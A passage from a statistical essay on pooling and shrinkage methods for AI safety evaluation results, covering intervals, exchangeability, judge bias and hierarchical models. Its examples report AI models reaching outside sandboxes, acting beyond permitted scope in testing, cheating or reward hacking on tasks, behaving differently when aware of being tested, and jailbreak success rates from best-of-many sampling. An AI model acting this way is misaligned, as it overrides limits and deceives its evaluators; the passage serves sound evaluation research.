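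The correction is still useful because it never gives a harm rate of zero, its errors at low rates overstate the danger, and it makes the log-odds finite. Medical researchers use a similar correction to compare two groups of patients. *Bayesian Methods for Meta-Analyses of Binary Outcomes* adds 0.5 to studies with no events in one group, but its conventional analyses have to leave out studies with no events in either. A safety analyst who dropped every model with a zero count would remove the models with the lowest observed harm rates and raise the common value for the rest.

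### Intervals after shrinkage

If μ and τ² are known, the posterior variance of a model's rate is sV, and the 95% interval is the shrunken estimate plus or minus 1.96√(sV). Using an estimate of s in this formula ignores the uncertainty in s, and if the estimate is zero, the interval has zero width. Morris and Tang simulated tables with 4, 10 and 20 groups and found that such intervals, when based on maximum likelihood, could cover the true value only 50% to 80% of the time. Coverage fell below 50% as the real differences between groups approached zero. Intervals based on the flat prior for τ² still covered the true value about 95% of the time or more.

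Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, gives a correction that an analyst can compute by hand. For five models shrinking toward their average, let b be 2/χ², with an upper limit of ½. The estimate keeps 1 − b of each deviation, and its variance is

V(1 − 0.8b) + b²(rᵢ − r̄)².

The last term accounts for uncertainty in the shrinkage factor. It grows with a model's distance from the average, because an error in the factor shifts the estimates for extreme models the most. The table compares three 95% intervals for the cheating results, all assuming independent runs and a common standard error of 1.44 points.

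| Model | Around the raw rate | Estimated s put into the formula | Morris |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.3% to 16.9% | 10.8% to 15.5% | 10.8% to 16.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.6% to 14.2% | 8.9% to 13.6% | 8.7% to 13.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.0% to 10.6% | 6.4% to 11.1% | 5.5% to 11.1% |

Ignoring the uncertainty in s shortens every interval by 17%. With Morris's correction, GPT-5.4's interval is less than 1% shorter than the unshrunk one, and the interval for GPT-5.5, which is near the middle, is 6% shorter. The same method shortened the intervals by 37% on the baseball data, where 18 players gave a better estimate of the variance and their true averages differed little. Those intervals still covered all 18 later averages.

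Morris's 95% coverage is an average over both the randomness in the test results and the draw of the true rates from a normal distribution. Coverage for a particular model can be very different. With s = 0.5 and both μ and τ² known, the simple interval covers the true rate 99% of the time for an exactly average model, 78% of the time for a model two between-model standard deviations above the average, and 41% of the time for a model three above.

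The true rates may also not be normally distributed. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, prove that a nominal 95% interval based on the normality assumption can have average coverage as low as 74%. Coverage can fall furthest under heavy shrinkage. If s is at least 0.3, it falls by less than five percentage points.

The robust interval is centred on the shrunken estimate but is wide enough for any distribution of true rates with the same variance and kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Shrinkage biases each estimate by an unknown amount, but the variance of the true rates limits how large these biases can be on average. The method finds the worst pattern of biases within that limit and sets the width to give 95% coverage even in that case.

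This guarantee also holds for fixed true rates, but only on average across the models in the table. Coverage of 99% for four models and 79% for the fifth would satisfy it. Armstrong and colleagues openly accept this, since shrinkage also gives up accuracy for some units to improve accuracy overall. They show that the units with poor coverage are largely those whose estimates shrinkage makes worse.

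The proof also requires the number of units to grow without limit. In simulations with 100 units and normal errors, average coverage was at least 91.8% in every scenario for the robust intervals, but fell as low as 79.2% for the normal-based ones. The simulations did not test tables as small as five or 20 models, and the paper describes exact guarantees for finite samples as an open problem.

An evaluator who wants 95% coverage for each model separately can gain little from shrinkage. Armstrong and colleagues cite a result that such an interval can be at most 15% shorter on average than the usual one, even if its designer happens to guess the true rates.

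## Whether AI models can be treated as draws from one distribution

The empirical-Bayes estimates so far assume that the models' true harm rates come from one distribution, and that nobody could have guessed beforehand which models would have high or low rates. Statisticians call the second condition exchangeability. That condition is doubtful for AI models because evaluators usually know a good deal about a model before testing it, such as who built it, what safeguards it has and how its predecessor behaved.

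### What exchangeability means

The true rates θ₁, …, θₖ are exchangeable if reordering the models does not change the rates' joint probability distribution. With three models A, B and C, rates of 5% for A, 10% for B and 40% for C must be as probable, before the tests, as each of the five other ways of assigning those rates to the models.

Exchangeability is a stricter assumption than expecting the same harm rate from every model. An analyst evaluating two models from each of two developers may expect the same rate from all four, but also believe that models from the same developer have similar rates. The four rates are then not exchangeable, because swapping two models across developers changes which pairs are expected to be similar.

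Exchangeable rates need not be independent, and empirical Bayes relies on a link between them. If the rates were independent draws from a fully known distribution, an analyst could still reduce error by shrinking toward its mean, but would learn nothing about a fifth model from the results of the other four. When the distribution is unknown, those results help the analyst estimate it, so four low rates make a low fifth rate more likely. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that an exchangeable sequence that could continue indefinitely behaves like independent draws from one unknown distribution. An analyst who accepts exchangeability for all the models that might be added to a table has therefore accepted the statistical model behind empirical Bayes.

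Rates can be exchangeable without being similar. Rates of 1%, 1% and 80% are exchangeable if nobody can tell in advance which model is the bad one. However, rates of 10.0%, 10.1% and 10.2% are not exchangeable if the order is known, although pooling them would add almost no bias. If an analyst has good reason to expect a model's rate to lie δ points from the common value and shrinks the estimate toward that value anyway, the expected bias is (1 − s)δ. In the earlier example with a between-model standard deviation of 5 points, a known difference of 10 points produces a bias of 6.4 points with 20 tests and 0.7 points with 475.

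### What James–Stein guarantees without it

The James–Stein theorem treats the true values as fixed numbers and does not assume they are exchangeable. It holds even for unrelated groups, so the objection that AI models are too different to share a distribution does not refute it.

But a reader of a safety table usually wants to know about one model. By Zou and Liu's condition, shrinkage toward a fixed centre μ lowers a model's expected squared error only if its true rate θ satisfies

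(θ − μ)² < 2τ² + V.

With a centre of 10%, a between-model standard deviation of 5 points and 20 tests, the limit is 9.7 points, so shrinkage improves the estimate for a model whose true rate is below about 20% and worsens it for one whose rate is higher. If the models are exchangeable, nobody can tell beforehand which ones lie beyond the limit, so the average gain is a fair expectation for each. It is no longer a fair expectation for a model that the evaluator already has reason to think is far from the centre. The theorem still holds and the total error still falls, but the estimate for that model is likely to get worse.

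### Developers and safeguards

Models from one developer share training methods and safety staff, so their rates may be similar. On Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark, for example, both of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models score about 1%. Among the nine closed models listed earlier, differences between developers account for about 65% of the variance in log-odds, after adjusting for the fitting of four developer averages to nine models. The nine are not a random sample of the benchmark's 20 models, so this estimate is rough.

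The developer can matter much less on capability tests. The Decoder reports AISI's success rates on expert-level cyber tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The two developers' averages differ by only 3 points, while models from the same developer differ by 19 or 20. The developer explains about 3% of the variance among these four models, so an analyst who grouped them by developer because of reward hacking results would group the wrong ones together.

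Safeguards can give otherwise identical models different harm rates. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Exchangeability fails in a table of jailbreak rates for those subjects, because anyone would expect Fable to have the lower rate. It also fails in a table of unprompted misbehaviour, because the two rows would be near duplicates, and a formula that counted them as separate draws would overstate the precision of its estimate of the spread between models.

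### Successive versions of one family

Two versions of the same model can differ more in their harm rates than models from different lines, so pooling versions of one model is not necessarily safer. In November 2026 Anthropic compared three of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate for Mythos 5.2 was close to that of Opus 5.5, which belongs to another Claude line, while the rate for its predecessor, Mythos 5, was more than twelve times as high.

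Capability can jump just as far in the other direction. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes results on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must compromise without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The lower Wilson bounds on the success rate are 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 74% for GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its upper bound is 24%.

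These intervals describe one network under one set of conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts, and that a setup error gave every model more initial access than AISI intended. On a single long task, a moderate gain in skill can move the success rate from near 0% to near 100%. The difference between the two models was smaller on a broader set of tasks. The security company Irregular tested both on 226 challenges, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

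A prior built from older models can fail completely at such a jump. Thesis9 recounts that no publicly released model had completed AISI's earlier corporate-network attack before Mythos Preview did in spring 2026. A table of the earlier models would have contained only zeros, so its estimated mean and between-model variance would both have been zero. That prior would have given Mythos Preview an estimate of 0% even after it succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. Refitting the prior with the new model included avoids this problem. If the table had held five earlier models with ten runs each, the moment formula would have given Mythos Preview 22% and each older model 1.6%.

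Whether a newer version should be expected to have a higher or lower harm rate also depends on what the test counts. With safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra is far more dangerous on the cyber range than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that, on its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope. An evaluator who knew only that Astra was the newer model would have had reason to expect a higher rate on the cyber range and a lower rate on the jailbreak tests.

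### A safe cluster and an outlier

The sandbox results also show what a single bell curve does to a table with two clusters. The three rates average 15.1%, a value that none of the models is near. Suppose that each rate came from 100 independent scenarios. The moment formula then gives a factor of 0.97 and these estimates:

| Model | Raw rate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 38.3% |
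| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 3.5% |

The formula adds little error because the outlier makes the between-model variance large, so the estimates shrink very little. But it doesn't improve them either. The results for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 could usefully inform each other's estimates, but the formula moves both estimates up toward a value that fits neither model. The error grows when a model has few tests, because its estimate then depends less on its own results and more on the middle of the distribution, where there are no models.

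None of this proves that the three rates were not exchangeable. A population may contain many safe models and a few unsafe ones. If nobody can tell them apart beforehand, their rates are exchangeable but not normally distributed, and a prior with a more suitable shape can fix the problem. If the rates are not exchangeable, the analysis has to use the information that distinguishes the models, and some was available in this case.

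### Models tested because they looked risky

The information about Mythos 5 came from an earlier incident during AISI's testing of the model on a cyber challenge. The model took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The raw rate is 21%, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 35%. Anthropic then investigated the model further, and anyone who had read about the incident would have expected Mythos 5 to do worse than its successors in the sandbox.

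Choosing a model for its bad results does not by itself invalidate a Bayesian estimate, provided that the analyst includes those results in the calculation. Suppose again that harm rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that a screening test of 20 runs gives one model a raw rate of 25%. Its estimate after screening is 15.4%. The evaluator then runs 20 fresh tests and observes a rate of 15%. The estimate based on all 40 runs is 15.3%. If the evaluator discards the screening results and treats the model as an ordinary draw, the estimate is 11.8%, which is too low because it ignores the results that led to the model's selection.

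Often the analyst cannot put a suspicion about a model directly into the calculation, because it comes from a developer's tip or from transcripts that worried someone. The analyst then has to judge how far to move the prior.

### Rates that measure different things

Pooling also assumes that the rates in a table measure the same quantity. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out when it makes sense even to compare two attack success rates. They treat each rate as an estimate of an attack success probability, which the tester must define with a threat model. The threat model specifies the criteria that make a response harmful, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The tester must also say how several attempts at one goal combine into one success or failure.

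Their first condition is conceptual coherence, which means comparing the underlying probabilities would support the claim in question. The second is measurement validity, which means the observed rates measure those probabilities. Together they are enough for a meaningful comparison. Confidence intervals address neither condition, because both concern systematic error.

A comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat shows how coherence fails. The published success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older method, GCG. For each prompt, Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses and selected the most promising one for judging, while GCG produced only one. If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 160 prompts without any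 jailbreak and counted a prompt as a success if any of its 50 responses was harmful. The success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% on that model, though with a slightly different judge.

Shrinkage makes such a mismatch worse because it adjusts estimates of one quantity using estimates of another. Suppose five models each have a 2% chance of responding harmfully every time they are given a prompt. Testers try each of 50 prompts once on three of the models. On the other two, they try each prompt 50 times and count a success if any response is harmful. Typical results would be 1 success in 50 prompts for each of the first three models and 32 in 50 for each of the other two. The moment formula treats this gap as real variation between models. With a factor of 0.97, the shrunken estimates are 2.8% for the first three and 62.7% for the other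 two, although all five are equally safe. The 2.8% is a poor estimate of the chance of success in one try, and the 62.7% is a poor estimate of the chance in 50 tries. Both are pulled toward the mean of 26.8%, which is not the probability of success under either procedure.

Differences in what counts as harm can also make similar models look different. Anthropic's Siren evaluation gives agents routine tasks in weakened sandboxes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases but misbehave much less often once there. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) puts the rates at 21–32% for reaching outside and 0.6–1.6% for misusing what they find. An analyst who compared one model's rate of reaching outside with another's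 rate of misuse would find a large difference even if the two models behaved almost identically.

The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to cheat. Two capability rates are therefore not ready to pool if one tester counts a task solved by cheating as a success and the other counts it as a failure.

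### Why shrinkage cannot repair a biased judge

Even when definitions match, the scoring can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that some were harmless, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Running more tests with such prompts would make the estimated harm rate more precise but would not correct this error.

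Errors by the judge, the person or program that labels each response, follow a simple formula. Let α be the true harm rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it also labels harmful. The expected raw rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true harm rate of 50% and a judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the expected raw rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system. An earlier study reported a real case, in which its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

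Shrinkage moves both rates toward their average, 53%. This narrows the false gap between the systems, but even full pooling leaves each estimate 3 points too high, because the average includes the judge's errors. If the judge overstated every model's rate by 5 points, the shrunken estimates would still be 5 points too high on average.

When the judge's bias varies from model to model, the formula for s mistakes it for a real difference. Let the bias have variance B across models, independently of the true rates. The best factor for estimating the true deviations is then

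τ²/(τ² + B + V),

but the factor estimated from the table aims at (τ² + B)/(τ² + B + V). As the number of tests grows, V vanishes and the estimated factor approaches 1, so a large evaluation reports the judge's bias in full. An analyst who could estimate B from a hand-labelled sample could treat it as extra error and shrink more. That would reduce the variation in the bias but not its average.

Correcting the scores directly is better. Rearranging the formula gives

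α = (expected raw rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR),

which returns 50% for both systems in the example. The evaluator needs separate error rates for each model, so somebody has to check a sample of each model's responses by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance this way. The correction also has a price. In the example TPR − FPR is 0.6, so dividing by it multiplies the sampling variance by 2.8, before counting the uncertainty in the error rates themselves. For rare harms the false alarms matter most. A judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones turns a true rate of 2% into an expected raw rate of 4.7%.

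Models can also bias their own results by recognising a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that internal readouts suggested awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this changes behaviour. If, for illustration, the same shares applied to the sandbox test and a model aware of the test never broke out, the rates in the remaining scenarios would be 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.2% for Opus 5.5, which reverses their order. Pooling the two models' results could not reveal this reversal.

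### Conditioning on developer, date or safeguards

A statistician who accepts these objections can still shrink each model's estimate, but toward a rate predicted by a regression on known features, such as developer, release date or safeguards, instead of toward the overall average. This assumes that the models are exchangeable conditional on those covariates, meaning that nothing else known about the models suggests which will be above or below their predicted rates.

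Each coefficient in the regression uses up one model's worth of information, so with q coefficients, including the intercept, the James–Stein constant falls from k − 3 to k − q − 2. The table shows the average reduction in total squared error as a share of what an analyst would achieve by knowing the prediction and the spread around it exactly.

| Models | Overall average only | One covariate, such as date | Four developers |
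|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 20% | None |
| 9 | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| 54 | 94% | 93% | 89% |

These are shares of a larger total, because a good covariate leaves less unexplained variation and so allows more shrinkage. Under the normal model with equal variances, a single covariate in a table of five models improves the estimates only if it explains more than half of the variance of the raw rates. Grouping nine models by four developers must also explain more than half, but with 20 models about 18% is enough. The 65% found in the reward-hacking rates would be enough even with nine models, but a figure as low as the 3% found in the expert cyber tasks would be enough only with more than about 100.

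Five models can support at most one covariate, and the analyst has to choose it before seeing the results. Trying developer, date and openness in turn and keeping whichever fits best repeats the mistake in the kidney-transplant study, whose shrinkage formula ignored the discarded predictors.

Release date is a reasonable predictor because capabilities have risen steadily, but a fitted line is less precise at the edge of the data and beyond, where the model that evaluators care about usually falls. If five models appeared at equal intervals and an analyst extends the line to a sixth at the next interval, uncertainty in the line alone contributes a prediction variance of 1.1 times the residual variance, compared with 0.2 times for a plain average of the five. The trend can also break. AISI found that the gap between open-weight models and the cyber frontier had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months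 it measured in 2025, but cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Mixtures, heavy tails and unpooled models

An analyst who suspects clusters but cannot identify them in advance can use a mixture prior, which assumes that each model belongs to one of several groups, and estimate which group from the model's results. For example, a mixture resembling the sandbox results might give two thirds of models a harm rate of 3% and one third a rate of 40%. After 20 tests of a new model, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it belongs to the unsafe group. The model's estimated harm rate is then the average of the two rates, weighted by the probability of each group.

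| Harmful outcomes in 20 tests | Probability of the unsafe group | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 25% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 88% | 35.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 39.8% |

A mixture avoids pulling a clearly unsafe model toward the safe ones, but going from three harmful outcomes to four nearly triples the estimate. Letting the rates vary within each group would make this jump smaller but require more parameters. A realistic version with two groups has five: two averages, two spreads and the share of models in each group. In the sandbox table, the unsafe group would contain only Mythos 5, so there would be one result for estimating its average and no data for estimating its spread.

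A heavy-tailed prior makes weaker assumptions. It has a single centre but allows for occasional models far from it, so it shrinks the estimates for ordinary models and leaves those for extreme models mostly unchanged. Suppose a raw rate lies ten standard errors from the centre. A normal prior with a shrinkage factor of 0.5 moves it by five standard errors, while a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of one standard error moves it by about half a standard error.

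A small table cannot show how heavy the prior's tails should be, so the analyst has to choose them in advance. If tables of five models were drawn from that t distribution, 82% of them would have no model more than three scale units from the centre, so most tables would give no sign that the normal prior was wrong. A heavy-tailed prior will also tend to treat a model with an extreme raw rate as a real exception, even when the rate is due to bad luck or to the judge misreading the model's style.

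The simplest remedy is to leave a model unpooled, report its raw rate with its own interval, and shrink only the others. This makes sense when the evaluator has a reason that predates the results, such as different safeguards or an earlier incident. The unpooled model keeps all of its sampling error, so 3 successes in 10 runs gives an interval from 11% to 60%. Shrinkage also helps the other models less because there are fewer of them. Going from five models to four cuts the achievable share of the reduction from 40% to 25%, and removing Mythos 5 from the sandbox table leaves two models, too few for the James–Stein formula.

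Removing a model from the pool because its result looks extreme is riskier. If five models have identical true rates, the highest raw rate is on average 1.16 standard errors too high. Leaving that model unpooled keeps all of that error in its estimate, and the average of the other four is then 0.29 standard errors too low.

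## Pooling across questions and pooling across models

The objections to treating AI models as exchangeable apply less strongly to test questions. A benchmark may have hundreds of questions that one team wrote to the same brief, while a safety table may list five models that differ in known ways. Statisticians who recommend partial pooling for AI evaluation often mean pooling over questions, tasks or subject areas, which leaves each model's harm rate almost unchanged. Evidence that this works therefore doesn't support shrinking models' rates toward each other.

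### Fixed and random effects

Suppose that k models all face the same m questions, and let yᵢⱼ be model i's observed harm rate on question j. A simple regression is

yᵢⱼ = αᵢ + qⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where αᵢ is the model's overall rate, qⱼ is the amount by which question j raises or lowers every model's rate, and eᵢⱼ is chance error with variance σ². An effect is fixed if the analyst estimates each of its values separately, without assuming anything about how they are distributed. It is random if the analyst treats the values as draws from one distribution and estimates that distribution's variance. A mixed-effects regression contains both kinds.

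Suppose first that the questions are random, with variance ω², and the models are fixed. The estimates are then

- for model i, its own average ȳᵢ;
- for question j, [ω²/(ω² + σ²/k)] × (the question's average − the overall average).

The question effects shrink, but each model keeps its raw rate, whatever the value of ω². If the models are random too, with between-model variance τ², the estimate for model i becomes

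ȳ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²/m)] × (ȳᵢ − ȳ),

which is empirical-Bayes shrinkage again. Take AISI's cheating table, with the earlier assumption of five runs per task and a correlation of 0.25 that is entirely common to the models. With fixed model effects, GPT-5.4 stays at 14.1% and Claude Mythos Preview at 7.8%. With random ones they move to 13.4% and 8.5%.

Pooling over questions changes a model's rate if different models faced different questions. If a model happened to get the prompts that were easiest to exploit, pooling lowers its rate. This corrects for the unlucky draw of prompts but doesn't pull the model's rate toward the other models' rates.

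Apart from shrinkage, the rate reported from a logistic regression also depends on whether it describes an average prompt and participant or is averaged over all of them. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), a study of human attempts to elicit harmful output, estimates a variance of 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants on the log-odds scale. With that much variation, a model that fails 4.7% of the time on an average prompt from an average participant fails about 13% of the time across all prompts and participants, because the most effective prompts add more failures than the weakest ones remove. Both figures are correct, but a safety report that gives only the first makes the model look almost three times as safe.

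Treating models as random also widens a study's claim to cover models it did not test. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) used three language models to rate how appropriately language learners express themselves. The reliability of the combined rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 when the models were treated as a sample of possible raters and 0.98 when they were treated as the only raters of interest. According to the tutorial, the higher figure supports only claims about these three models' ratings, and reports should state which kind of claim they make. Most readers of a safety table want to know about the models listed in it, which is a reason to treat them as fixed. But shrinkage may still reduce the total error for those models, since the James–Stein theorem does not require them to come from a population.

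### What red-teaming studies pool

Several studies of jailbreaks use mixed-effects regression, mostly with fixed effects for models. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* uses fixed effects for models and random effects for prompts and participants. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) applies the same specification to eight model releases, but reports that the fitting procedure did not fully converge. Outside safety research, *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, using fixed effects for models and questions and a random effect for papers.

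*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) uses a Bayesian regression with fixed effects for models and a prior on every effect. The prior gives negligible probability to effects larger than 4 in log-odds, but an effect of 4 would raise a rate from 2% to 53%, so the prior shrinks the estimates very little. A fixed effect with such a prior works like a random effect whose variance the analyst chose rather than estimated, so the width of the prior matters more than whether the effect is called "fixed" or "random".

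*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) is an exception. It covers 20,812 observations on five target models and includes the target model among its random effects. It studies how the wording of instructions to red-teamers affects their success, and compares the influence of instructions with that of the target model. It doesn't test whether the random effect gives more accurate rates for the five models.

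### HiBayES

AISI's own statistical framework pools at more levels. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a family of Bayesian regressions for nested data, in which questions belong to subdomains, such as one coding benchmark, and subdomains belong to domains, such as coding. The effects at each level come from a normal distribution centred on the level above. In the second of the paper's three examples, the log-odds of a correct answer follow this chain:

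- subdomain effect ~ Normal(domain effect, σ_subdomain);
- domain effect ~ Normal(model effect, σ_domain);
- model effect ~ Normal(overall mean, σ_model).

Each σ is the standard deviation at its level and has its own half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. When data are scarce, the scale of that prior determines how much the estimates shrink.

| Use case | AI models | What the regression pools | Prior scale for spread between models |
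|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two domains, coding and reasoning | None, as there is one model |
| 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Subdomains, domains and the two models | 0.1 |
| 3 | o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5-preview | Tasks, difficulty levels and the four models | 0.5 |

The first use case has a very tight prior on the spread between domains, with a scale of 0.1. Under this prior, there is a 95% probability that σ_domain is below 0.2 in log-odds, or about five percentage points near a rate of 50%. The results were 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, which puts each domain about 0.9 from their midpoint in log-odds. Under the prior, the chance that σ_domain exceeds even 0.5 is less than one in a million.

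The conflict did no visible harm because there were 1,257 coding responses and 6,768 reasoning responses. By an approximate calculation, the prior removed only about 2% of the gap in log-odds. With 20 questions per domain, it would have removed almost all of the gap. If the model had answered 9 of 20 coding questions and 17 of 20 reasoning questions correctly, the same regression would have estimated roughly 63% and 65%, instead of the raw 45% and 85%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from a prior to check that its implications are reasonable, which should reveal this problem.

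The second and third use cases do pool across models, and the prior makes a large difference there too. Applying the second use case's prior on σ_model to the AISI cheating table, assuming independent runs, would give an average shrinkage factor of about 0.38 and lower GPT-5.4's rate to about 12%. The third use case's prior would give a factor of about 0.69 and a rate of about 13%. Neither prior would suit the nine reward-hacking rates from Gray Swan, whose between-model standard deviation is about 1.8 in log-odds. Even under the wider prior, a spread that large has a probability of less than one in 2,000.

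In the second use case, the domain effects are also separate for each AI model, so a finding that coding is harder than reasoning for GPT-4o doesn't count as evidence that it is harder for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It would count in a regression with common domain effects, like the question effects qⱼ above. The third use case has common effects for tasks and difficulty levels.

Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and they write in their comparison with conventional methods that it "handles any dataset size". Their three use cases provide little support for this. The third comes closest, with ten repeats per task and model on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, but the whole dataset has 11,650 observations, and the model with the fewest has 789. Ten runs on each of many tasks can show how much tasks vary, whereas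 a safety table with 20 runs for each of five models has little information at any level. Luettgau and colleagues do not check their estimates from small samples against known true rates, so they can't show whether those estimates are accurate.

Its method for declaring two models equivalent is risky with small samples. If the narrower of two 95% intervals lies inside the wider one, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the models perform equally well. If one model has 3 harmful outcomes in 10 tests and another has 40 in 200, their intervals run from about 11% to 60% and from 15% to 26%. The two models would therefore count as equivalent, although the first model's harm rate could be twice the second's. Pooling across models would make such conclusions more common because it moves the estimates closer together.

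The third use case has a more useful result for safety testing. On most GAIA tasks, a model passed either every attempt or none. A binomial regression fits such results badly, so Luettgau and colleagues let each task's success probability vary around its predicted value according to a beta distribution. This beta-binomial model did better on an information criterion, which estimates how accurately a model predicts new data. Agents that cheat on the same few tasks every time would produce a similar pattern, and the beta-binomial model would give wider and more realistic intervals for their harm rates, even with fixed model effects.

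The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* notes in its summary that all three examples measure capability on public benchmarks. Luettgau and colleagues leave it to future work to predict one model's results from those of another model from the same developer or family.

### A comparison of four uncertainty methods

AISI's team has since compared its method with others on smaller amounts of data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which the team presented in July at ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026), a workshop at a machine-learning conference, covers four methods:

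- naive confidence intervals, which ignore the grouping of the data;
- the item-level bootstrap, which resamples individual items;
- the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results;
- hierarchical Bayesian regression, as in HiBayES.

It applied them to the same three use cases. The naive intervals and the item-level bootstrap produced biased estimates that could lead to false claims of a difference between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The Bayesian regression gave the most stable estimates on the agent benchmark, and its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

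Stability is useful to an evaluator who can do only a few runs and wants roughly the answer that many runs would give, but shrinkage produces some stability automatically. Multiplying every cluster-bootstrap estimate by one quarter would also make the estimates change only a quarter as much in absolute terms, and would usually make them less accurate. The regression in the HiBayES paper centres its prior for each reasoning effect on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1 in log-odds. That prior is weak, but it still pulls estimates toward zero when data are scarce, so it may explain some of the stability. The result is also about the benefit of extra reasoning, not differences in success rate between models.

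The bias may partly reflect the choice of what to estimate. In the first HiBayES use case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall accuracy is 78% if every question counts equally and about 66% if each domain does. Luettgau and colleagues describe 78% as an overestimate, because the reasoning benchmarks have over five times as many questions as the other domain. But 78% would be the right figure for someone whose workload had the same mix of questions. An evaluator who wants domains to count equally can average the two domain rates without any pooling.

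### NIST AI 800-3

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own case for mixed-effects regression, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) used simulations and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages).

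NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. The same distinction applies to GPT-5.4's cheating rate on AISI's tasks and its rate on all tasks of that kind. According to the report, the usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark while the difference in their generalized accuracy remains uncertain.

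For generalized accuracy, the mixed-effects regression gave estimates similar to the simple averages but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the data. NIST's summary identifies question difficulty as a random effect but does not state whether the effects for the 22 models are fixed or random.

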